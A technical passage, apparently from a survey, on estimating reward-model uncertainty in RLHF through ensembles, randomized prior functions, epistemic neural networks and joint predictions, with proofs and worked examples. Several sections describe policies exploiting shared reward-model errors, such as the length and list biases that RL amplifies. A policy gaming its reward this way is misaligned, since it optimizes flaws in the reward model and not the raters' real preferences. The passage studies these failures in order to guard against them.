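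The other remedy is to compute each member's score difference between two responses, then take the standard deviation of those differences across members. This works on any prompt and needs no change to training, but it requires something to compare each response with. In best-of-n sampling, this can be each member's average score over the n candidates. Subtracting that average in the example again gives −0.5 and 0.5 for every member.

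Computing two widths separately and then combining them does not have the same effect. *RewardUQ* bounds the probability that one response beats another by pairing the top of one reward interval with the bottom of the other. With the uncentred scores above and c = 2, the difference of 1 would have an interval from −19 to 21, even though every member gives exactly that difference. Centring removes most of this excess width. But a member that overrates one response often overrates similar ones too, and adding the widths ignores how these errors cancel in the difference.

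### Errors that all members share

Suppose each member's error on a reward difference is s + e_k, where s is common to all members and the e_k are independent, with mean zero and variance v. The error of the ensemble's average is then s plus a remainder with standard deviation √(v/K). Adding members shrinks the remainder but doesn't change s. Because s shifts every member equally, it has no effect on the width u, and the expected value of u² is v. If s = 3, v = 1 and K = 5, the average is wrong by about 3, give or take 0.45, while the width is about 1. If s = 0 instead, the width is still about 1, which is more than twice the typical error of the average.

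Random variation in the votes is one source of error that ensemble members share. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and 75 pick the first. The fitted reward difference is log 3 = 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23 because another hundred raters would have split differently. Flexible networks trained to convergence on the same votes will all reach 1.10 whatever their seeds, so their spread is zero. Bootstrapped members train on different resamples of the votes, and their standard deviation is about 0.23. The radius of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's ellipsoid covers this sampling error. An ensemble that varies only the seed therefore measures how much the outcome depends on randomness in training, which is not what the proofs require.

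In practice, reward models trained on the same data do not fully converge. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the ensemble members started out disagreeing much more than with clean labels, even though they all trained on the same flipped labels. Presumably the networks fitted the contradictory labels in different ways. Disagreement also rose as PPO moved the policy away from the training data. With clean labels, the variance nearly tripled when the policy optimized the ensemble's average score. The spread therefore increases on unfamiliar responses, at least where the members' errors differ.

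A shared backbone adds another kind of error common to all members of the ensemble. If it maps a correct proof and a subtly flawed one to the same feature vector, each head must score the two proofs equally, so the heads show no disagreement about which is better. Ahmed and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that, with a shared backbone, disagreement among heads was only weakly related to the reward model's error. Fine-tuning or LoRA can separate the two proofs, but all the members still start from the same representation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, while models from other runs scored those responses lower.

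Members can also make the same mistake because they learned the same pattern from the comparisons. Suppose the compared answers ran from 100 to 300 words, raters preferred the longer ones, and three members learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra hundred words. For an answer of 2,100 words, they predict gains of 18, 20 and 22 points over a 100-word answer. The width has grown to 2, but if raters like the two answers equally, the mean prediction is 20 points too high. A pessimistic rule would need a coefficient c of at least 10 to remove the longer answer's advantage.

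In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with a dialogue assistant, about 8% of the responses in the comparison data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists with three of the five individual reward models, and also with the ensemble, even though its members came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are informative near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but that optimization moves the policy into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They expect that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way.

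### Estimating the width from a few members

Even the disagreement that an ensemble can measure is hard to estimate from a few members. If their scores are Gaussian, the relative standard error of the estimated variance u² is √(2/(K − 1)). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives this error as about 71% for five members. It credits Coste and colleagues with ensembles of up to ten, but they compared only three, four and five. The last column of this table gives the range that contains u 95% of the time, as a multiple of the standard deviation that infinitely many members would have.

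| K | Ensembles of this size | Relative error of u² | Range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ahmed and colleagues' heads | 100% | 0.16 to 1.92 |
| 5 | Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues | 71% | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 8 | *RewardUQ*'s LoRA adapters | 53% | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| 20 | *RewardUQ*'s heads and dropout masks | 32% | 0.68 to 1.31 |

Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 members.

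The optimizer makes this imprecision worse because it selects for responses whose width is too small by chance. In an ensemble of five, the same five members score every response, so if they happen to give similar scores to some style of answer, they will do so every time the policy produces it. Generating more responses will not correct the underestimated width.

The Gaussian formula can also understate the problem. Hahami and colleagues give an example of a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two score it low. Suppose a fifth of all possible members would score such a response low. The chance that an ensemble of five contains none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%. In that case, the members would agree closely and the response would receive little or no penalty.

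Researchers have usually chosen K by the performance of the final policy, which can level off at a K much smaller than a precise estimate of the width requires. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gain from three members to four and, in most cases, little from four to five. Ahmed and colleagues cited this work as showing no gain beyond three members, which slightly misstates the result. Ensembles whose members differ only in their heads make a larger K practical, but those members share the most, so the developer gets a precise estimate of a narrower kind of disagreement.

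### Disagreement in larger models

If larger networks agree more simply because they are larger, a narrow width would be weak evidence that the reward is accurate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, began with a case where agreement must increase with size. He divided models into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured how much the averages disagreed. If a single model's prediction has variance v, the average of J models has variance v/J, so 64 models per group cut the standard deviation to an eighth. In a toy problem with four data points, the disagreement shrank as the groups grew, even far from the data. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into progressively larger groups, their disagreement on unfamiliar images also shrank, and it became somewhat less useful for detecting those images.

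Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already works like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. He trained groups of ten small networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell on both the digits and unrelated images such as pictures of clothing. Disagreement still became slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits. If reward models behave similarly, u could still rank responses correctly by uncertainty, but a coefficient c tuned on a small model would be too small for a large one. The ranking may not always remain reliable. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who had earlier observed the same decline in disagreement, found that detection became significantly worse for networks trained on small colour photographs.

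Kirsch acknowledges that the cause remains uncertain. He extracted ten differing subnetworks from a single wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble, which is consistent with his hypothesis but does not prove it. He also tentatively connects the effect to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks, and states that in the limit all members compute the same function. The standard form of the theory does not imply this. The limit fixes the kernel, which governs how training on one example changes predictions on others, but each network still starts as a different random function. Training removes those differences at the data points and leaves part of them elsewhere, so infinitely wide networks can still disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

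Kirsch did not test reward models, and the evidence on them does not separate the effect of size from that of the starting weights. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models from different pretraining runs, at sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, two such models chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue. But the members of most reward-model ensembles start from identical pretrained weights and differ only in a small new head and the order of the data, so they may agree closely at any size without being right.

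## Randomized prior functions and when an ensemble samples from a posterior

Resampling the comparisons makes the members of an ensemble differ, but only where the data vary. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with eleven data points evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with a target value of 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. When they trained small networks on bootstrap resamples, the networks disagreed widely to the right of the data, since some resamples omitted the 5 and others repeated it. Far to the left, every network predicted almost exactly zero, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights showed almost no disagreement anywhere.

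This does the most harm to an algorithm that learns by trying actions. If an agent has received only zero rewards, every member of its ensemble trains on zeros, and the members may all predict zero for untried actions too, which leaves the agent no reason to try them.

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to build disagreement into the members. Each member k consists of two networks, a trainable one f_k and a random one p_k that never changes, and its prediction is their sum:

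r_k = f_k + p_k.

Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. Near the data, f_k therefore cancels p_k's contribution, and the members agree. Far from the data, the loss does not make f_k cancel p_k, so the differences between the random networks remain in the members' predictions. The random network is called a randomized prior function because it acts like a guess made before any data is observed.

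Osband and colleagues tested the idea in a game on an N by N grid, where an agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an unbroken series of moves to the right earns the reward of 1. All other strategies earn zero or less, and an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find the rewarded one. On grids of up to N = 60, the learning time of 20-member ensembles with random prior networks grew roughly as N³. Ensembles that used only the bootstrap could not solve the larger grids. In another task, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, the ensemble with prior networks was the only one of four algorithms that ever earned a positive reward.

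The developer chooses the scale of the prior networks, which largely determines how wide the error bar is where there are no data. In the pole task, an agent with a small prior scale soon settled for doing nothing, while with a large scale, training took longer to cancel the prior.

### The exactness proof

In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this kind of ensemble samples exactly from the posterior. The simplest case has one unknown number θ with prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One measurement of θ, with noise of variance 1, gives y = 2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is N(1, 1/2).

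Now let each ensemble member draw a noisy copy of the measurement, ỹ, from N(2,1) and a guess θ₀ from the prior. It then minimizes

(ỹ − θ)² + (θ − θ₀)²,

which gives θ = (ỹ + θ₀)/2. Across members the mean is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, so the members have exactly the posterior distribution. If every member uses the original y = 2, or if every member uses θ₀ = 0, one of the two variances disappears and the result is 1/4.

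With n measurements, a member's estimate is the sum of its n noisy targets and θ₀, divided by n + 1. The two sources of randomness then contribute as follows:

| Measurements n | Posterior variance | Variance from noisy targets | Variance from the prior draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Noise in the targets supplies almost all of the variance when data is plentiful, but without data the only source of variance is the prior draw. An ensemble that randomizes only its data can therefore be very confident in regions where it has no training data.

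The general proof is just as short. Let the rows of X be the feature vectors of M measurements and let y hold the targets. The noise variance is again 1, and the prior on the d weights is N(0, I/α), where α is the prior precision. The posterior is Gaussian, with

covariance P = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ and mean PXᵀy.

Each member draws ỹ = y + w, where w is fresh noise from N(0, I), draws θ₀ from the prior, and minimizes

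|ỹ − Xθ|² + α|θ − θ₀|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = P(Xᵀỹ + αθ₀). This is a linear function of Gaussian draws, so it is Gaussian, and its mean is PXᵀy. The noise in the targets contributes XᵀX to the variance of the bracket, and the prior draw contributes α² · (1/α)I = αI. Therefore

covariance of θ = P(XᵀX + αI)P = P.

A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian, so each member is an exact posterior sample. Substituting θ = θ₀ + θ' gives the form with two networks. The prediction becomes θ₀·x, which is drawn at random and then held fixed, plus θ'·x, which training adjusts, and the penalty becomes α|θ'|². Osband and colleagues only sketch this proof. Lu and Van Roy had already written out the algebra in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017), and they noted that the result was older.

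The result also connects ensembles to the confidence ellipsoid of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. If the rows of X are the feature differences in M comparisons, and α = ηM, then P equals W⁻¹/M, where W is the matrix that defines their ellipsoid. The standard deviation of a very large ensemble on a feature difference z is then their width u(z) divided by √M. So in the linear-Gaussian case, a properly randomized ensemble reproduces the shape of the theoretical set, but not its radius, without computing or inverting a matrix.

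### Randomizing only the prior

Many practical ensembles omit the noise in the targets. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) analysed one kind, the anchored ensemble, in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Every member trains on the original targets, with a penalty for moving its weights away from its own random anchor θ₀. This corresponds to the last column of the table. If the data reduce the variance in some direction to a fraction q of the prior variance, the anchored ensemble's variance is only q² of the prior variance. After 99 measurements the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, but the ensemble's is 0.01. The absolute shortfall, √q − q, is modest, never more than 1/4 of the prior standard deviation. But a pessimistic rule favors responses with narrow error bars, and the ensemble understates those error bars by the largest factor.

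Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct the variance. For one measurement, anchors with variance 2 give 2/4 = 1/2, as required. But the right width depends on how much the data reveal about each parameter, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. Pearce and colleagues therefore draw the anchors from the prior and accept the bias. They point out that the bias vanishes where the data reveal nothing (q = 1) or everything (q = 0), and argue that large networks have many directions close to one of these extremes.

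Anchoring the weights and adding a fixed network are equivalent in a linear model, but Osband and colleagues found that with deep networks, anchoring gave little or no benefit on the grid, while adding a fixed network helped a great deal. They suggest that a penalty spread over a huge number of weights controls the output poorly, and that the initial weights already have to be chosen to make training work well.

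### From measurements to votes

Several steps of the proof fail for reward models, beginning with the noisy targets. Each vote is 0 or 1. If Gaussian noise turned a 1 into 1.5, the usual loss would keep falling as the fitted reward difference grew, and only the penalty would keep that difference finite. Developers therefore randomize the votes by resampling the comparisons or giving each one a random weight.

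With enough data, this has nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise. Let v be a vote, p the fitted probability of a 1, and z the feature difference. The comparison contributes (v − p)z to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Multiplying that contribution by a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 adds noise with covariance (v − p)² zzᵀ. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this averages p(1 − p) zzᵀ, which equals the curvature that the comparison adds to the log-likelihood and therefore the term that replaces zzᵀ in the posterior. Bootstrap counts have a mean of 1 and a variance very close to 1, so ordinary resampling works, as does the method that Osband and colleagues used, which includes each observation in a member's training data with probability one half.

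With few votes, the bootstrap fails as it did with the zeros. Suppose the dataset is three votes on one pair of responses, all for the first response, and the reward difference has an N(0,1) prior. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.8. But every resample contains three votes for the first response, so with θ₀ = 0 every member fits a difference of 0.88 and the spread is zero. If each member draws its own θ₀ from the prior, the spread becomes about 0.6. The prior draws restore most of the uncertainty, but the spread is still too small, as Pearce and colleagues' analysis predicts.

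Randomized priors also make it more important to work with reward differences. No amount of data removes p_k's contribution to the free constant b(x), so the spread of a single response's reward never shrinks to zero.

The proof also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but reward models often train for only one or two passes over the data. Stopping early preserves part of each member's starting point, which acts like a prior draw with the wrong weight. In the one-parameter example with n measurements, the prior draw should make up a share 1/(n + 1) of the final estimate. Gradient descent in small steps, without a penalty, leaves a share e^(−nt) of the starting value after training time t. Stopping at t = 0.69 gives the correct share of 0.5 for one measurement, but for nine it gives 0.002 instead of 0.1. No single stopping time is therefore right for both well-covered and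 poorly covered directions.

Linear heads on a frozen backbone come closest to the exact setting, because the reward is linear in the weights that training adjusts. But adding prior functions to these heads cannot make them disagree about differences that the backbone's features miss. The same limit applies to the reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 pairs of random and trained heads on one backbone that stays frozen while the heads train.

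### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but in the limit of infinitely wide layers, each weight moves so little during training that a linear approximation becomes exact. Even in this limit, ordinary ensembles do not sample from a posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why, and how to change the ensembles so that they do.

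Two functions describe a network in this limit. G(x,x') is the covariance between the outputs of a randomly initialized network at x and x'. H(x,x'), the neural tangent kernel, determines how much a training step on x' changes the output at x. Suppose training uses squared error and a single data point x₁ with target y. A network that starts as the random function f₀ ends up as

f(x) = f₀(x) + h · (y − f₀(x₁)), where h = H(x,x₁)/H(x₁,x₁).

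This would be an exact posterior sample if the starting functions had covariance H. Their covariance is G, which is smaller because H includes contributions from training the weights in every layer, while G equals the last layer's contribution alone.

Suppose H is 2 at each point and 1 between the points, and G is 1 at each point and 0.6 between them. Then h = 0.5, and the variance of an ordinary ensemble at x is 1 − 2(0.5)(0.6) + 0.25 = 0.65. This differs from the posterior variance, which is 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5 if H is the prior covariance and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if G is.

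He and colleagues fix this by giving each member a fixed random function with covariance H − G, which supplies the missing variance. They build the function from the network's gradients at initialization, which adds almost no computation. Each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior with prior covariance H. When the targets are noisy, members also need noise added to their targets and a penalty on their weights, as in the linear proof. Standard randomized priors with those two additions still don't sample from this posterior, because their random functions come from ordinary initialization and have the wrong covariance. He and colleagues prove that the repaired ensemble is always at least as uncertain as the standard one. Whether the extra uncertainty is appropriate depends on whether H is a sensible prior covariance for the problem, which the theory does not establish.

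Training only the last layer of a wide random network is an easier way to get an exact posterior sample. The trained network is then a sample from the posterior with prior covariance G, at least for noise-free targets, but its earlier layers learn nothing from the data.

The evidence at finite width is mixed. In a toy curve-fitting test with 20 data points and networks with 512 units per layer, the repaired ensemble matched the exact posterior, while standard and randomized-prior ensembles were overconfident away from the data. On flight delays, the repaired ensembles predicted slightly worse than standard ones when the test data resembled the training data, but better as the two diverged. In a test that mixed handwritten digits with unfamiliar letters, they cut the error rate among moderately confident predictions by more than 15 percentage points. In a harder test that mixed small colour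 photographs with street-view house numbers, repaired ensembles of convolutional networks with 100 channels per layer showed no clear benefit.

Pearce and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing anchored ensembles with the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks on Boston house-price data. The gap shrank as they used more and wider networks, but a small one remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units. On standard regression benchmarks, anchored ensembles clearly beat ordinary ones when the data contained almost no noise. When noise dominated, ordinary ensembles did as well or better, though they had the advantage of estimating the noise separately for each input. Preference data are more like the noisy benchmarks, because human votes are very noisy.

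Neither paper fully extends the linear proof to class labels. He et al. treat classification as regression on numerical targets and rescale the predictions afterwards. Pearce et al. keep the usual classification loss and randomize only the anchors. The wide-network theory also assumes that a network's features hardly change during training, but fine-tuning a reward model's backbone is meant to change them.

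### Ensemble sampling

A separate body of theory analyzes how well an agent performs when it uses an ensemble, without establishing whether the ensemble matches the posterior. Lu and Van Roy formally proposed ensemble sampling, which replaces the posterior draws of Thompson sampling with random draws from K ensemble members. In each round, the agent picks a member at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that member. It then updates every member with the observed reward plus fresh noise, as in the linear-Gaussian proof.

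An ensemble that is too small can permanently miss the best action. Suppose one action is known to be worth 1 and another is untried, with prior N(0,1). A member will choose the untried action only if its own prior draw is above 1, which has probability 16%. With five members, there is a 42% chance that none of them will, and the agent then never tries the action even if it is worth 3. Thompson sampling makes a new draw each round, so it will eventually try the action. Reducing the ensemble's chance of failure below 1 in T requires a number of members proportional to log T, or 54 members for T = 10,000.

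The example also shows why analysis is difficult. The exactness proof assumes a sequence of actions fixed in advance, but here the members' random draws help determine the actions. The agent takes the untried action only if some member's draw for it was high, so once the agent has data on that action, the members are no longer samples from the posterior. A fixed preference dataset doesn't have this problem if the raters made all their comparisons before the members were drawn.

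Lu and Van Roy studied linear bandits with A actions and d features. They claimed that the regret of ensemble sampling exceeds that of Thompson sampling by at most ε times the gap between the best and worst actions in each round, if

K ≥ (4A/ε²) · log(4AT/ε³).

For A = 100, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 880,000 members. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in the proof. The last step equates the total regret of the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the ensemble agent's history with the regret of Thompson sampling itself. But a Thompson sampling agent would have chosen different actions earlier and so would have a different history.

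Qin and colleagues, who include both of the original authors, gave the first rigorous bound. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the regret averaged over the prior is at most

C₁√(dT log A) + C₂T√(A log(6TK)/K),

where C₁ stays bounded and C₂ grows at most as √d. The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second is the price of using K members. The second term shrinks to the size of the first, up to logarithmic factors, when K reaches about AT/d. With 100 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100,000 members, or ten for every round. Thompson sampling needs only one draw per round, so an ensemble of this size would defeat the purpose.

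Later proofs removed the dependence on the number of actions. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) showed that on the order of d log T members are enough for regret of order (d log T)^(5/2) · √T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept the same ensemble size and lowered the regret to order d^(3/2) · √T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the corresponding bound for Thompson sampling. It also recommends adding more noise to each member rather than adding members, since more noise requires no extra computation.

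| Result | Members K | With A = 100, d = 10, T = 10,000 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy | (4A/ε²) log(4AT/ε³) | 880,000 for ε = 0.1 | Each true reward, but the proof is flawed |
| Qin and colleagues | AT/d | 100,000 | Average over a Gaussian prior |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | d log T | 92 | Each true reward |
| *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* | d log T | 92 | Each true reward, with lower regret |

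The last three rows leave out constants, and the second also leaves out logarithmic factors.

All four results concern rewards that are linear in known features and that the agent observes as noisy numbers, so they do not cover votes or trained backbones. Qin and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to very wide networks, because gradient descent approximates posterior inference in that limit. The analysis by He and colleagues complicates this, because ordinary training gives ensemble members the wrong covariance. Even for a linear head, d log T would be about 38,000 with d = 4,096 features and T = 10,000 rounds, whereas reward-model ensembles have had between 3 and 100 members.

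These sizes are enough for the proofs, but much smaller ensembles may work in practice. In Lu and Van Roy's simulations with independent actions, the number of members needed to stay close to Thompson sampling grew more slowly than the number of actions. They also tested a problem with 100 actions, where a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs generated the rewards. An ensemble of ten had lower regret than the best-tuned version of a standard method that explores at random, and an ensemble of 50 had even lower regret.

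## Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

Large ensembles of full reward models take a lot of compute to run. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to get many plausible functions from one large network and one very small one.

### The epistemic index

A conventional reward model computes r(x,y) from a prompt x and a response y. An epistemic neural network adds a third input, the epistemic index z, and computes r(x,y,z). The index is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, independently of x and y. Each value of z defines a complete reward function, and the variation across these functions represents epistemic uncertainty. Drawing one z and acting on the resulting function is an approximate form of Thompson sampling, which *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies to reinforcement learning.

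The width u for a pair of responses is the standard deviation, over draws of z, of

r(x,y,z) − r(x,y',z).

Both responses need the same z, so that the free constant b(x) cancels.

An ensemble is the special case in which z is drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to K and r(x,y,z) is the score from member z. With dropout, z is the random mask. An ordinary network that ignores z also fits the definition, as does a network whose output varies arbitrarily with z. The definition only fixes a format, so whether the variation matches real ignorance depends on the architecture and the training.

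Epistemic neural networks are a broader class than Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on the weights of a given network. Osband and colleagues proved that an epistemic neural network can reproduce any Bayesian one, but that the reverse is false. This is because every draw from a Bayesian neural network is a function that the given network could compute by itself, whereas an epistemic neural network can add the output of a second network.

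### The epinet

That second network is the epinet. Added to a reward model, it would work as follows:

1. The base network reads the prompt and response once and produces its usual reward r₀(x,y), along with a feature vector φ, typically its last hidden layer.
2. A "stop gradient" lets the epinet read φ but prevents the epinet's errors from changing how the base network computes φ. Osband and colleagues found that this made performance on new data more reliable.
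3. The program draws z from a standard Gaussian. A small trainable network h and a fixed random network p each turn φ and z into a vector of the same length as z.
4. The output is r(x,y,z) = r₀(x,y) + z·(h(φ,z) + p(φ,z)).

Training averages the usual loss over several draws of z. The fixed network p is a randomized prior function, and h learns to cancel it where there are data. Suppose, for simplicity, that z is either +1 or −1, that the base network predicts a reward difference of 0, and that p adds 3z to this difference. If many raters have compared the pair and split evenly, training moves h's contribution to −3z, and the predicted difference is 0 for both values of z. If the data contain no similar pairs, h's contribution stays near 0, and the predictions for the two values of z stay near +3 and −3.

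The savings come from running the base network only once. With 4,096 features, an index of 10 numbers and one hidden layer of 50 units, h and p have about 206,000 weights each. A hundred draws of z then take about 41 million multiplications, while one pass through a 7-billion-parameter base model takes about 7 billion per token. But an epinet that reads only φ misses whatever φ leaves out, as do separate heads on a frozen backbone.

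Osband and colleagues proved that an epinet can sample from the exact posterior of a linear model with Gaussian noise. As with ensembles, the proof requires adding noise to the training targets, but here the noise must depend on the index z. They give each data point i a random unit vector c_i and add s(c_i·z) to its target, where s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. This gives each target the right amount of noise, but the noise on targets i and j has correlation c_i·c_j when it should have none. The correlation is typically around 0.18 in magnitude when z has 30 components. It vanishes as the number of components grows, so the result is exact only in the limit.

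For class labels, they suggest a bootstrap that drops data point i whenever c_i·z is below a threshold. They didn't use it in their main experiments, and they note that image labels usually contain little noise. The bootstrap matters more for reward models because human votes are very noisy.

### Predicting several votes together

A marginal prediction gives the probability of a single vote. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of several votes. An epistemic neural network computes it by multiplying the probabilities under each z and then averaging over z:

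P(v₁, …, v_τ) = E_z[p(v₁|z) · … · p(v_τ|z)],

where τ is the number of votes. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards would treat the votes as independent.

Suppose two prompts ask about Welsh inheritance law, and for each of them the first response assumes that a certain statute is still in force while the second assumes that it isn't. A coin-flip model predicts that raters are evenly divided on both comparisons. A one-fact model predicts that 95% of raters will pick the first response in both comparisons if the statute is in force, and 5% if it is not, and gives each case a probability of one half. Both models predict 50% for each comparison, but their joint predictions differ:

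| Votes on the two comparisons | Coin-flip model | One-fact model |
|---|---|---|
| First response in both | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| First, then second | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Second, then first | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Second response in both | 0.25 | 0.4525 |

If a rater picks the first response in the first comparison, the coin-flip model still predicts 50% for the other comparison. But in the one-fact model, the probability that the statute is in force rises to 0.95, and the prediction for the other comparison rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

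Marginal log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual vote, cannot distinguish the two models, because it is 0.693 per vote for both, whichever is right. Both are also perfectly calibrated, since over many such questions half of the votes go to each side. Their joint log losses differ. If the one-fact model is right, its average joint loss is 1.01, against 1.39 for the coin-flip model. If raters are evenly divided, the one-fact model's loss is 1.92 and the coin-flip model's is still 1.39, so joint log loss also penalizes a model for predicting connections between votes that don't exist.

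Joint predictions also determine the epistemic variance. For two votes on the same pair, it equals the probability that both votes go to the first response minus the square of the marginal probability. In the one-fact model this is 0.4525 − 0.25 = 0.2025, matching the epistemic part of the variance for the legal answers in the earlier decomposition.

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, point out that a joint loss equals the sum of the marginal losses of a model that updates after every label, which in the example is 0.693 + 0.314 = 1.007. They argue that marginal loss is the right measure for a model that stays fixed after training, and joint loss for one that keeps learning. Their argument concerns predictive performance, however, and a pessimistic algorithm needs the epistemic variance even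 if its reward model never changes.

### Why decisions need joint predictions

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show that perfect marginal predictions can lead to poor decisions. In one example, a service recommends two of four films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first type almost certainly enjoys the first film and dislikes the second, and the other type has the opposite taste. The third film appeals to the first type with probability 0.73 and to the second type with probability 0.5, and these probabilities are reversed for the fourth film. The marginal probabilities are therefore 0.50, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.62. Recommending the two films with the highest marginals leaves a 13% chance that the viewer enjoys neither, whereas recommending the first two almost guarantees that the viewer enjoys one of them.

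Another example resembles the problem of choosing which responses raters should compare. An agent has a set of actions, and all but one give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The remaining action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. The agent should try this action first, because a single trial reveals the reward it will always give. But the marginal prediction is the same for every action, so an agent with only marginal predictions has to search at random, and the time it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions.

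Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions lead to good decisions on average. Suppose a decision earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on τ labels, and the joint prediction for those labels has an average KL divergence of ε from the exact posterior prediction. The decision that looks best under the approximate prediction then earns, on average, at most √(2ε) less than the best decision under the exact posterior, or 0.2 less when ε = 0.02. This average is over inputs from a fixed distribution, so a small joint loss does not protect against overoptimization, and neither does high test accuracy.

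For repeated choices among A actions, they bound the average regret per round of a version of Thompson sampling by a term that shrinks over time plus

A/√(2τ) + √(2ε).

With ten actions and τ = 10, the first of these two terms is 2.2, which is more than the maximum loss of 1 per round. Reducing it to 0.01 would require accurate joint predictions over 500,000 steps. The theorem therefore shows why joint predictions matter in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that accurately predicts ten labels jointly will lead to good decisions.

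Not everyone accepts joint loss as a useful measure. Wen and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Wang, Sun and Grosse, who found that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint scores in practice and preferred to measure the correlations between predictions directly. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because how much a joint test reveals depends on how researchers choose its inputs. Randomly chosen inputs in a high-dimensional problem usually have little to do with each other, so their joint loss is close to the sum of their marginal losses. Osband and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and in their image experiments they use dyadic sampling, which fills each test with repeated copies of two inputs.

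### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of artificial classification problems with known true probabilities. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns one of two classes to points in a plane. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labeled points, at three levels of noise, and then predicts either one new label or ten together. The score is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and lower is better. Even exact Bayesian inference would score above zero, because the training data do not fully reveal the random network.

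| Method | Calibration error | Marginal loss | Joint loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop (a Gaussian for each weight) | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that turns z into weights) | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
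| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The marginal losses are nearly identical. Ordinary ensembles and dropout barely improve on a single network's joint loss. Adding prior functions to an ensemble cuts its joint loss by a quarter, mostly when there are few training points. The ensemble with prior functions has the second-best joint loss in the table, despite having the worst calibration error. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which would sample from the exact posterior given unlimited time, has the lowest joint loss but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

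The researchers then used six of the methods, leaving out MCMC because it takes too much computation, for Thompson sampling with 1,000 actions described by 50 features. Total regret over 50,000 rounds correlated strongly with joint loss on the Testbed but not significantly with marginal loss. With only six methods, much of the correlation may reflect the single difference of whether a method uses prior functions. When the researchers varied the width and activation function of the network that generated the labels, the ranking on joint loss changed little, but the ranking on marginal loss sometimes reversed.

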